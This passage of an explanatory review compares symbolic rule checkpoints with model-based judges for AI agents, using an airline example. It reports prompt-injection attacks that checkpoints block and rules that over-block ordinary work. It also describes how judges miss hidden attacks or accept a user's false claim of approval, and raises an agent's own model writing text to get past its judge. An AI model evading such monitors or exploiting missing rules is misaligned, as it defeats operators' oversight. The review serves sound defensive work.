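Refusals without a reason significantly reduced the share of tasks the agents completed (p = 0.007). When refusals came with a reason, the drop was 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference in completed tasks between the two kinds of refusal could also be chance (p = 0.13), but the agents clearly repeated refused actions less when given a reason. The 2-billion-parameter model tried each refused action 1.9 times on average without a reason and 1.4 times with one.

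These results only partly support Hong and colleagues' explanation. Giving reasons for refusals helped, but it didn't raise success above the level without a checkpoint. Even with a reason, more than nine in ten refused actions never ran in corrected form. That is the right outcome for many of them because no correction would make the action permissible, as when user 17 tries to cancel user 22's ticket.

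When a correction exists, a program can sometimes find it. Sankar and colleagues replayed their refusals and searched for small changes that would make each call permissible. The program found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown. At the airline, the agent would also have to ask the customer again, because the refund would go to a different card from the one the customer requested.

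### Loops and abandoned tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, give the most pessimistic account of what happens after a rejection. They ran two small open models on τ-bench with a model-based judge that could reject a proposal up to three times per turn. They report that in nearly 85% of cases, the agent found no safe alternative after a rejection and either looped or stalled until its turns ran out. The share of tasks completed after a rejection was about 21% at best and close to zero in some retail settings.

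The more detailed figures are less alarming. More than 95% of the rejections were isolated, and only 28 runs reached the limit of three in a row. In those, the reason for rejection was the same each time, so more attempts would have helped little. The rejections made little difference to success rates, which were low anyway: 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no other error, and 21.3% for runs without any problem. The system also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as a plain agent, but much of that increase came from extra model calls for planning and judging, which a symbolic layer doesn't make.

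A badly written rule can create a loop that no agent can escape. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate the retail policy, the requirement to identify the customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer was identified. Retrying could not work, and a message that the customer must first be identified would only have sent the agent back to the same blocked tools. Their compiler now detects this pattern before the rules take effect, but it checks each rule separately, so it can still miss two rules that each block the tool the other one needs.

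The checkpoint therefore also needs a plan for when the agent reaches the retry limit. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the system accepted the last proposal after three rejections so that the run could continue, which a real checkpoint must never do. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a safer design that permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the conversation and the reasons for all the refusals. If the agent keeps proposing to cancel ticket 410, an airline employee can then explain the rule to user 17 or find another solution.

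### Rules that stop ordinary work

Agents lose the most completed tasks when a policy refuses too much. Sankar and colleagues also tested their checkpoint on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, using a policy that let the agent read customers' records and public data but not change anything. When the attacker addressed the agent directly, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of them required changing something.

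The telecom tasks rarely need changes, and the same policy left success on harmless tasks there at about 75%. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. How much a rule interferes with legitimate work depends on how often that work requires the action it forbids. An airline that banned its agent from making cancellations would prevent every wrongful cancellation, but user 17 would have to phone to cancel.

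Rules about where an argument came from can also block legitimate tasks. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. All attempts to send money to the attacker's account failed, whereas 46.5% of attacks had succeeded without the rules. Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. One of the blocked tasks was to pay a bill saved in a file. The biller was genuine, but the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the file.

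In the chat program Slack, a similar rule interfered much more with harmless tasks. An early version had no effect because it checked an argument that the tool didn't have, and 15 of 105 attacks led to a harmful call. With the corrected rule, no attacks did, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. People often ask an agent to act on something it will find while reading, which the rule forbids.

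### When models verify their own actions

A developer could try to avoid these problems by having the model check its own proposals, since it can consider the context. *VerAct* (Nguyen, ICLR 2026) compared the two approaches on tasks with limits such as a maximum dose of medication or a spending threshold. When the models verified their own actions, performance dropped by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the failures and wrong arithmetic for 33.5%.

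A program handles both of these easily. To apply the airline's daily refund limit, a model has to find today's refunds in a long conversation and add them up correctly, while the symbolic layer already has the running total.

In VerAct, the model proposes actions and a symbolic layer checks them. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, it completed 80.1% of tasks and violated no constraints. A rival approach, in which a model writes the checking code, completed only 15.4%. The lack of violations again follows largely from the design. Measuring how much checking lowers task completion would also require the same models' completion rate without any check.

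Checks by a model also take longer than checks by rules. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before every change, and its simulated conversations took 74% longer. Their own rules run in microseconds, and even a solver takes only milliseconds.

### Tether and a model-based judge on the same sessions

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether, a symbolic checkpoint, with a judge already in commercial use, the Auto Mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In Auto Mode, a model reviews each proposed command. They gave recorded coding sessions to Tether and to an open-source version of Auto Mode running Claude Sonnet 5. They tested the judge twice, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions. The sessions came from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering.

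| | Tether | Auto Mode, default rules | Auto Mode with Tether's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both benchmarks:** attacks caught (of 344) | 100% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Harmless sessions blocked (of 1,590) | 4.7% | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| **MonitoringBenchHonest:** attacks caught (of 199) | 100% | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| Harmless sessions blocked (of 218) | 2.3% | 35.3% | 14.7% |
| **LinuxArena:** attacks caught (of 145) | 100% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
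| Harmless sessions blocked (of 1,372) | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

With its default rules, the judge often blocked file edits that the task explicitly allowed. The added policy corrected many of these errors, but the judge then applied the list of permitted network addresses inconsistently and let more attacks through. Both versions missed attacks hidden inside scripts. The judge's verdict on the same session could also change between runs.

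Results differed greatly between the benchmarks, which the combined figures don't show. On LinuxArena, the judge with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless sessions as Tether did. A developer might reasonably prefer the judge for that kind of software engineering. On the system administration tasks, Tether was far better on both measures.

The comparison also favours Tether in several ways. Sistla and colleagues scored only sessions in which Tether could trace every action and had a model of its effects. The 100% therefore covers only attacks that Tether can follow, and the comparison leaves out sessions where a judge might have caught something Tether can't detect. They also refined Tether's policy on traces from these benchmarks, while the judge had no comparable tuning. When they did give the judge the policy, they copied it in Tether's formal language,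 with a short explanation. The judge might have done better with a policy in plain English, or with a stronger model than Sonnet 5.

### False blocks when attacks are rare

Attacks made up 344 of the 1,934 sessions in this comparison, or about 18%, but they are far rarer in real use. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, Tether would stop it but also wrongly block 4.7% of the other 9,999 sessions, or about 470.

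In general, let *p* be the share of sessions that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks the system catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions it blocks. The number of false blocks per attack stopped is

*f* (1 − *p*) / (*r* *p*)

| One attack in 10,000 sessions | False blocks per attack stopped | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | about 470 | none |
| Auto Mode, default rules | about 1,060 | 1 in 12 |
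| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | about 390 | 1 in 9 |

Only a lower false-block rate can improve this ratio much, because Tether already catches every attack in the test. To reach one false block per attack, Tether would have to block only 0.01% of harmless sessions. Even if we count only the 17 blocked sessions in which Tether overestimated what the agent had read, the rate is 1.1%, or more than 100 false blocks per attack.

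Whether 470 false blocks per attack stopped is too many depends on how much disruption each one causes and how much harm the attack would have done. If a person needs two minutes to review each false block, stopping one attack takes about 16 hours of work. That is worthwhile if the attack would have exposed every customer's data, but not if it would have obtained one refund of 180 dollars.

There are far fewer false blocks per violation stopped when the violations are an agent's own mistakes, because these are much more common than attacks. If the airline's agent breaks a rule in 2% of 10,000 conversations, the same false-block rate gives about 460 false blocks for 200 violations, or roughly two for each violation stopped. At GPT-5's violation rate of 20%, the checkpoint would stop about five violations for every false block. The airline's false-block rate should also be lower than Tether's,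 because its checkpoint compares exact database fields and doesn't rely on system calls to infer what a command did.

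## What the rules cannot check

A checkpoint can apply every rule correctly and still let the agent cancel the wrong trip. Suppose user 17 asks to cancel the Paris trip on 3 May, which is ticket 204, and the model proposes cancel_ticket(206), a Paris trip on 13 May. The proposal passes because ticket 206 belongs to user 17, nobody has flown on it, and the refund of 180 dollars is within the daily limit. If the symbolic layer's confirmation box lists only the destination and the refund, it looks the same for both tickets, so user 17 clicks "confirm" and loses the 13 May trip.

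The rules describe what the airline permits, and they allow user 17 to cancel either ticket. But the booking database doesn't record which one the user wants to cancel.

### Permitted actions and wanted actions

Sankar and colleagues sort the violations their checkpoint stops into five categories, including malformed calls, calls that skip a required earlier step and calls the policy prohibits outright. The call cancel_ticket(206) fits none of them. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which classifies the causes of agents' failures, separates misunderstanding the user's intent from departing from a policy. It also has a category for requests that lack necessary information. "Cancel my Paris trip" would belong there, because it could refer to either of two tickets held by user 17.

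An agent can therefore obey the whole policy and still fail the customer. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, agents behind the checkpoint failed between 28% and 52% of their tasks. Some of these failures probably came from agents doing too little, so the figures don't measure unwanted actions alone.

Translating the call into logic more faithfully doesn't close the gap. Several steps lie between what user 17 wants and what the software does:

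1. User 17 wants to give up the trip on 3 May.
2. User 17 types a request.
3. The model interprets the request and writes cancel_ticket(206).
4. The symbolic layer translates the call into a formula, in which ticket 206 becomes cancelled and the day's refunds rise by 180 dollars.
5. The tool carries out the call.

A proof can guarantee that the formula matches the call and that the tool does what the formula describes, but the mistake happened earlier, when the model turned the request into a call. Wu and colleagues write that their system makes agents "losslessly formalize their intentions", but they define the intention as the content of the structured call. A lossless translation of cancel_ticket(206) is therefore a formula about ticket 206, whether or not the user asked to cancel that ticket.

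The symbolic layer could compare the call with the request only if somebody first turned the request into a rule, such as "cancel only a ticket dated 3 May". In *Sapien* (2026), before the agent starts each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A program then refuses any call that the policy doesn't allow. If the model wrote the rule about the date, the program would refuse cancel_ticket(206). The model writes the policy before the agent reads any email, so an instruction hidden in an email couldn't change it. But the model that writes the policy can misread the request just as the agent did. Hong and colleagues object to single-task policies for this reason, and add that asking users to write a formal policy for every request would be impractical.

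*MetaPermit* (2026) has a model rate each call instead. The model classifies the tool as directly fulfilling the request, a necessary step towards it, merely supporting it or unrelated to it, and rates whether the arguments match what the user asked for. Fixed rules then allow or refuse the call based on these ratings, and the system refuses if it can't read the model's output. The ratings are still a model's judgement, however. For cancel_ticket(206), the tool is the right one, so blocking the call depends on whether the model detects that the ticket has the wrong date.

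People also disagree about what an agent should do when a request's wording differs from its apparent purpose. The benchmark LPS-Bench classes an agent as unsafe if it "adheres too rigidly to instructions while ignoring implicit intent". Hong and colleagues dispute this, arguing that when an agent updates medical records, following the explicit instruction may be better than guessing what the doctor meant.

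### Requirements that resisted rules

Even a written policy contains requirements that no program can check. The 33 that Hong and colleagues couldn't turn into rules fall into four groups:

| Kind of requirement | Example | The difficulty for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | A medical assistant stays neutral and gives no medical judgement | Many wordings can convey a judgement |
| No invented information | The airline's agent gives only information that came from the user or a tool | A program would have to compare the meaning of each sentence with its source |
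| Set procedure | When booking a flight, the agent asks for the customer's details before the trip details | The steps are questions in a conversation, so there are no tool calls to put in order |
| Common sense | The agent offers compensation only if the user explicitly asks for it | Somebody has to interpret what counts as asking |

Rewording can make some of these enforceable, but the new rule may be stronger or weaker than the original. For the booking procedure, Hong and colleagues suggest a stronger version that splits the work between sub-agents, so that the trip stage can't begin until an earlier stage has collected the customer's details. This requires rebuilding part of the agent. An ordinary web form would be the safest first stage, because a model that talks freely with the customer could still ask about the trip too early.

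The compensation rule blocks tool calls for compensation until the user writes that exact word, which is stricter than the original policy because a user can ask in other words. But the rule is also weaker, because the policy forbids unrequested *offers*, and the model can still write "I could get you a voucher for the delay" without calling a tool.

Some common-sense terms, such as privacy, have no agreed meaning. Hong and colleagues compare two privacy benchmarks. Under MobileSafetyBench, an agent should ask permission every time before it shares private information, while under MPCI it should judge whether sharing is appropriate in the social setting. A company could enforce the MobileSafetyBench standard with a confirmation box once it had listed which data are private, but the MPCI standard requires judgement in each case.

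The requirements about tone and invented information apply to messages, which a checkpoint for tool calls usually lets through. A message can do real damage even when no tool runs. If the agent tells user 17 that ticket 204 stays refundable until departure, but the airline stops refunds a day earlier, user 17 may wait, miss the deadline and lose 180 dollars. Hong and colleagues cite a similar case from 2024, in which Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

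Besides using fixed templates, the airline could have a program extract every amount and date from a draft message and require each one to appear in a tool result or in the user's messages. This check would catch a promise to refund 280 dollars for ticket 204. It would miss "you'll get everything back", and it would accept a correct amount attached to the wrong ticket.

### Harm that breaks no rule

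An agent can also do harm through actions that the policy deliberately allows. Suppose a coding agent is asked to tidy up the file that calculates the airline's refunds. It must be able to edit that file, so it could add a line that doubles every refund to one account. Sistla and colleagues call this a semantic attack, because the harm is in the meaning of the code. Banning edits to the file would prevent the attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing its task. A rule could require the new code to pass the company's automated tests before it goes into use, as long as the agent can't edit the tests. But the tests would reveal the fault only if they included that account.

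Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor can handle 28.2% of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena, the two benchmarks they used to test Tether, because judging those sessions requires understanding the content of the agent's work. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve databases or background processes, which Tether can't trace but can block or refer to the user.

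It isn't clear whether these percentages refer to all the sessions the team could replay or only to those outside the main comparison. The benchmarks include many sessions with deliberate sabotage, so the shares may differ in ordinary coding work. Still, roughly a quarter of the sessions in this estimate were of a kind that Tether can't check, which limits what its perfect score shows.

Other harms get through because nobody thought of them. Suppose the airline's agent can split a group booking to find cheaper seats. It does this for a family and puts a six-year-old on a different flight from the parents. The family owns the tickets, the fare is correct and the parents clicked "confirm" on a lower price. Default-deny doesn't help, because a rule permits this tool. Once somebody notices the problem, the airline can easily add a rule that keeps children with an adult.

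Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier proves only that an action violates none of the written rules, not that the action is safe. They also point out that an attacker can search for a missing rule and exploit its absence while satisfying all the written ones.

The trusted state can also be wrong. Suppose a partner airline operates the first leg of ticket 208 and sends its boarding records overnight. User 17 flies to Rome in the morning and asks to cancel the ticket in the afternoon. The database still lists the leg as unflown, so the checkpoint approves a refund for a flight that user 17 has taken. Locking the record during the check doesn't help, because the record was already out of date.

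The airline could refuse cancellations between a partner flight's scheduled departure and the arrival of its boarding record. This would wrongly block passengers whose flight is late, and it wouldn't help when a record is false. If a clerk has entered ticket 305 under user 17 by mistake, the ownership check will let user 17 cancel it.

### Rules that no monitor of single runs can enforce

Better data and more complete policies would reduce these problems, but some rules are impossible to enforce by watching an agent and refusing steps. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. A run is the sequence of steps that a system takes, which may go on forever. The monitor follows the run and stops it just before a step that would break the policy. Let P(σ) mean that the policy accepts the run σ. Schneider derives three conditions:

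- **The monitor judges each run by itself.** The policy must therefore be a condition P on single runs, and the system obeys the policy if P holds for every run.
- **The monitor has no information about the future.** If P fails for the steps so far, written τ, the monitor can't wait for later steps to put things right, because the run might end at any moment. P must therefore also fail for every continuation of τ, so ¬P(τ) ⟹ ¬P(τσ) for every σ.
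- **The monitor must act after a finite number of steps.** If P fails for an endless run, it must already fail for some finite beginning of that run.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Informally, it requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite step. "Nobody cancels a flown ticket" and "no other tool before the login succeeds" are both safety properties. Schneider's monitors end the run at a violation, whereas the airline's checkpoint gives the model a reason and lets it try something else. This makes the agent more useful, but Schneider explains that it doesn't let a monitor enforce more policies.

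A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the airline eventually pays every refund it owes. However long a customer has waited, the airline could still pay later. The steps taken so far therefore never violate the rule, so the checkpoint never has a step to block.

Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. After a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it. At the airline, the checkpoint could refuse every call except the refund after a cancellation, until the model proposes the refund. If the model ends the conversation instead, the refund remains unpaid.

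Many rules combine both kinds of property. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates an earlier theorem that every condition on single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "each cancelled ticket brings exactly one refund" combines "never more than one refund", which the checkpoint can enforce, with "at least one refund eventually", which it can't.

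Adding a deadline seems to solve the problem. "The airline pays within seven days" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment, when the seventh day ends. But the checkpoint would have to stop the clock to prevent it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. They compare two rules:

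| Rule | What would break it | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure, no login for at least three units of time | a login, which the monitor can block | yes |
| After a request, delivery within three units of time | the clock, which the monitor can only observe | no |

A policy writer can use the same test. A checkpoint can enforce a rule only if every violation is a call the checkpoint can refuse.

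Basin and colleagues mention research on more powerful monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress them. For refunds, the practical answer is an ordinary program, which the airline could run every night to find cancelled tickets without a refund and send the payments. Keeping the promise to customers would then depend on that program and the bank, so the agent couldn't break it by ending a conversation early.

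### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements can't be decided by looking at any single run. Clarkson and Schneider call them hyperproperties. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary rule defines a set P of acceptable runs, and the system obeys it if every run in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty defines a collection **H** of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it if T is one of those sets (T ∈ **H**).

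One of their examples is a service agreement that requires the average response time over all runs to stay below one second. A run with a ten-second delay may be acceptable if such delays are rare, so judging that run requires considering the others.

Another example is noninterference, which requires that secret activity has no effect on what outsiders can observe. Suppose the airline's agent contacts a medical desk about a passenger whose file contains a confidential note. The contact reveals the note only if the agent would not have made it otherwise. The checkpoint cannot determine this, because it observes only what the agent did. It cannot check equal treatment for the same reason, since that depends on what the agent would have done for a customer with a different name.

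The airline can compare how the agent treated two customers who both asked for a refund if it treats all its conversations as one long run, as it does when it keeps a customer's refund total from one conversation to the next. But this record doesn't show what the agent would have done for the same customer in other circumstances. Testers can check that by giving the agent two copies of a file that differ only in the note. A consistent difference in behaviour suggests a leak. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the testers have tried only a few notes and a model can behave differently each time.

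A stricter rule about single runs can sometimes replace a comparison. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce such a rule, which guarantees that nothing leaks but also forbids harmless runs. For example, the airline could bar the agent from contacting anyone outside the conversation while it handles a passenger's file, whether or not the file contains a note. Nobody could then learn about the note from the agent's contacts, but the agent couldn't call the medical desk for a passenger who needs help.

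Refusing actions can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so nobody can learn it from the list of possible outputs. If somebody restricts the system to always output the secret bit, it does nothing it couldn't do before, but anyone who knows of the restriction can now read the secret from the output. Similarly, if an airline rule refused cancellations only for passengers on a confidential watch list, a passenger could find out about the list by trying to cancel.

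### Why open-ended agents are harder to cover

All these limits apply to the airline's agent, but rules are also much harder to write for a general-purpose agent. The version of τ²-Bench that Hong and colleagues used has 16 tools, so a few people can go through them in an afternoon and ask what could go wrong with each. An agent with a command line or a web browser can take more kinds of action than anyone could list, and the same action can be right in one task and wrong in the next.

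Only one of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues found for general-purpose agents contains checkable rules, and each rule applies to a single task. For example, the agent must ask permission before it clicks the "Create group" button on GitLab, a website for software projects. That rule doesn't help when the same agent shops online. However, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents also lack checkable rules for the whole agent, so an agent with few tools may still lack a usable policy.

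Even a simple rule is hard to define when an agent's tools can do many things. Schneider discusses a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The ban works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep inside the system. The definition takes one line if the agent can send data only through an email tool, but an agent with a shell could also upload a file or request a web address that contains the data.

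A checkpoint can block any call whose effects it can't model, but then the agent loses much of its usefulness. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on DTap, such calls made up 13% of those the checkpoint blocked. They used tools such as general shell commands, and the checkpoint blocked them whether or not they were harmful.

Tether's rules restrict effects instead of listing commands. A rule against sending secret files to outside computers makes sense for almost any task and covers every program that Tether can trace. General-purpose agents can therefore have some firm rules, mostly about where data goes and which files stay unchanged. Rules about whether the agent did the job properly have to be specific to the task.

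### What a partial guarantee is worth

A rule can limit the damage from a mistake without detecting the mistake, so the guarantee is useful even though it doesn't cover misunderstandings, misleading messages or unforeseen harms. The daily limit of 500 dollars doesn't check whether the customer wanted a refund, but it caps the refunds that one customer's account can receive in a day, whether mistaken refunds result from a misunderstanding, a planted instruction or a fault in the model.

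Rules can also make mistakes reversible. The airline could require that any seat the agent cancels stays reserved for 24 hours so the customer can take the ticket back. The symbolic layer can enforce this without information about which Paris trip user 17 meant. If user 17 notices the wrong date in the cancellation email within that time, they can still recover ticket 206. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions serves the same purpose. This delay also works for general-purpose coding agents, so a firm rule about one very harmful action is possible even where a complete policy isn't.

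Partial guarantees can also be combined. Schneider shows that when several monitors work together, the system obeys all their policies, because ruling out further runs can never break a safety property. The airline can start with five rules for its most expensive mistakes and add a sixth later without proving the first five again. This doesn't extend to the other kinds of requirement, because an additional refusal can keep a refund from ever being paid or, as with the watch list, reveal a secret.

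Wu and colleagues consider their method better suited to "enumerable, non-negotiable rights" than to broad commercial constraints. Most of the airline policy can become rules, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic for narrow agents. Hong and colleagues also call the overall share of requirements they found enforceable a conservative lower bound, because other methods might cover more.

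But a high share doesn't guarantee that the rules cover the most harmful mistakes. The medical assistant's checkpoint has no rule about dosage units, so it could pass an order for grams of a drug instead of milligrams even while enforcing all its other rules. A hospital should list the mistakes that could kill a patient and write rules for those first.

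## Dividing the work among rules, model-based judges and people

A language model or a person could catch many of the mistakes that the airline's rules allow, such as cancelling the wrong Paris trip. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these extra checks.

### Rules first, or rules only

Hong and colleagues would use rules to enforce every requirement they can and model-based judges for the rest. They have in mind companies that cannot accept even one leaked patient database. Such a company needs certain actions to be impossible, and a judge can only make them rarer. Moving a requirement into a rule also gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. Judges are still useful where nobody can write a rule, for example to detect invented information. Choosing between a rule and a judge is an engineering decision, because rewording a requirement so that code can check it takes work,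 while relying on a judge leaves some risk.

Wu and colleagues are stricter about high-privilege actions, such as moving money or changing permissions. They accept judges for general content but trust only formal checks for these actions, because a text that deceives one model may deceive another. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. In their payment test, the judge blocked 83% of attacks in the runs with GPT-5.2 and only 53% in those with GPT-5.4. Their case is most persuasive if the agent's own model might be working against its operator, because it could then write whatever would get past the judge. The drawback is that an action no formal rule can cover has to wait for a person or be unavailable to the agent.

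At the airline, both positions would lead to the same design for refunds. They differ over actions that are both powerful and hard to describe in rules, such as rebooking a family after a cancelled flight. Hong and colleagues' approach would allow a judge for these actions, but Wu and colleagues' would not.

### The argument for three layers

A third position is that no single layer of checks can be enough. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on the order in which information arrives. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

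| What has to hold | When a check becomes possible | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan follows the policy and the caregiver's request | as soon as the plan exists | the plan enters a room during a rest period |
| The environment is one in which the robot may act | when the sensors have reported | Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure |
| The movement is physically safe | while the robot is moving | a resident steps into the corridor |

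Suppose the robot has the same plan on two days, but Room 15 is open on one and closed on the other. A check based only on the plan must give the same result on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. Similarly, a check of the environment can't replace a check of the movement, because a resident may step out after the sensors have reported. The policy check can't wait for the later information, because the robot might already have done something irreversible.

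Bensalem and colleagues' claim is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns stages of checking more than separate pieces of software. It doesn't rule out a single program that checks the plan, then the room, then the movement, but that program would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. They want the boundaries visible so that an auditor can measure how reliable each layer is.

Those measurements give a lower bound for the whole system. If the layers hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

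P(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If each layer works in 99% of runs, the bound is 3 × 0.99 − 2 = 0.97. In the worst case, the layers fail in different runs, so their 1% failure rates add up to 3%. The bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently. If they do, the probability that all three work is 0.99³, or about 0.9703, which is only slightly above the bound.

For an airline with 10,000 conversations a day, a bound of 0.97 still allows up to 300 failures a day. Strengthening the other layers also can't fully make up for a weak one. For example, with assumed probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, the bound is 0.77. If the middle layer drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 only increases it to 0.73.

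Each of these layers guards against a different problem, so every additional layer lowers the bound. Adding a second check against the same problem can raise it, because a bad call gets through only if both checks miss it. If a rule and a judge each miss 1% of bad calls, together they miss at most 1%, and only 0.01% if their errors are independent. Two judges are less likely than a rule and a judge to err independently. Bensalem and colleagues point out that even different leading models share much of their training data.

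Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities for agents. The usual statistical methods assume independence, but each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones. Changing the model also makes the old estimates obsolete.

### Does the argument apply to software?

The airline's agent doesn't move physically, so the layer for physical movement has nothing to check. The rest of the argument also depends partly on physical facts, because a robot can't undo entering the wrong room, whereas a database can discard an unfinished change. The airline can therefore combine the three stages into one by checking its policy and the current state of the ticket inside the transaction that cancels the booking. If the check fails, the booking is unchanged.

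A boarding scan, a running shell command or the bank's answer can still change the outcome after an early check. To handle hidden and changing state, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a proof that every modelled effect of a call respects the contract, whatever permitted changes happen before the call runs. At the airline, the rule "refunds go only to the original card" could have such a proof, since a boarding scan doesn't affect it. A proof for "refund only unflown tickets" would need the airline to lock the record first, because a scan could otherwise change the ticket's status before the refund.

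So a software agent needs each fact checked when the fact is known and can no longer change before the action. This doesn't always require three layers.

The airline could also use an idea from the environment layer. Besides allowing or forbidding action, that layer sets how much freedom the robot has under current conditions, including which tools it may use and how long it may work before the next check. If a partner airline's boarding records are late, the checkpoint could let the agent look up tickets on that partner's flights but not cancel them. This restriction would apply even when no single call looks suspicious, because the data behind the rules are unreliable.

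### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google was offering a commercial judge for tool calls in Preview, its label for an early release. The judge checks each call against company rules written in plain language and against the user's request, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026).

According to Google Cloud, the check works like this:

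1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and a gateway outside the agent intercepts it.
2. The gateway looks up the rules for this agent and sends them to a policy engine with the proposed call and the conversation.
3. A language model in the engine decides whether the call matches the user's request and whether it obeys the rules.
4. If both answers are yes, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a refusal and a reason.

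In Google's example, a finance team's agent can read files, send email and delete drafts. One rule restricts unreleased quarterly results to addresses within the company. As Pogorelec reports, the judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

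A fixed rule can compare an address with the company's domain, but it can't detect whether an email paraphrases the quarterly results. Data labels could stop the deletion because the agent had read an untrusted document, but they would also stop it if the user then asked the agent to delete the drafts. A model-based judge can distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the user didn't. It could also refuse cancel_ticket(206) when user 17 has asked about 3 May, provided the date of ticket 206 appears in the conversation.

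Some of Google's other examples don't need a judge. In one, the judge refuses an 89-dollar refund because a rule forbids automatic refunds above 75 dollars. Code can make that comparison without error. AWS also lets people write policies in plain language, or directly in Cedar, but its gateway applies them deterministically. A mistake in a translated rule persists until somebody finds it, but a judge that reinterprets the policy on every call can make a new mistake on any of them.

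### How a judge can be wrong or misled

The Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, says that a judge's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. Sehrawat recommends running a trial in which the judge only records its verdicts, and using the judge alongside other controls. In the comparison with Tether, the judge in Claude Code's Auto Mode missed about one attack in twelve.

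The judge's information can also be wrong. It bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so Sehrawat advises putting facts such as the date of an earnings release into the instructions. If the company moves the release and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will use the old date. A rule could instead read the date from the company's calendar.

Google Cloud's guide to best practices contains a more worrying example, which it presents as correct behaviour. A rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a manager has approved the $50,000 budget, the judge finds this approval in the conversation, and the campaign starts without anyone having asked the manager. With such a judge, user 17 at the airline could get a larger voucher by writing that a supervisor had agreed to it. The symbolic layer would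 check the airline's own records for the supervisor's approval.

Vague rules cause further errors. The same guide warns against limits such as "reasonable" and "too expensive" and recommends exact amounts. That is good advice, but code could usually enforce a rule with exact amounts.

Like the symbolic layer, the judge checks tool calls but not ordinary messages. The engine cuts off long descriptions (at 750 characters for a tool), so a warning at the end may never reach the judge. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* adds that the judge can't check answers that the model streams word by word. The document's sample settings refuse calls when the engine is unavailable, which is the safer default.

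### Letting a rule overrule a judge

The simplest way to combine a rule with a judge is to run a call only if both allow it. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives working code for moderating comments on a website. A model classifies each comment as safe, for review, or to be blocked. Fixed rules then check for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. In one example, the model rates a friendly product review as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The code keeps the model's reasoning next to the rule's, so a reviewer can see why their results differed.

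In this design, the rules can only make a verdict stricter, so the guarantee for each encoded rule holds despite any error by the judge. The guarantee would be lost if the judge could overturn a refusal, for instance because user 17 told it an emotional story about ticket 410.

Using both the rules and the judge causes more false blocks. If the rules block 1% of harmless calls and the judge blocks 5%, the combination blocks between 5% and 6%. The airline should run the rules first, because they are much faster and the judge doesn't need to check calls they have already blocked.

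### Letting a judge supply facts to a rule

A judge can also answer narrow questions and leave the conclusion to a program. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built such a system to check a chatbot's answers. For each fact that the policy mentions, such as "the user asks for help with a crime", a model gives a probability that it is true. The system calculates this from the scores *q* that the model assigns to the next words "True" and "False":

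*p* = *q*(True) / (*q*(True) + *q*(False))

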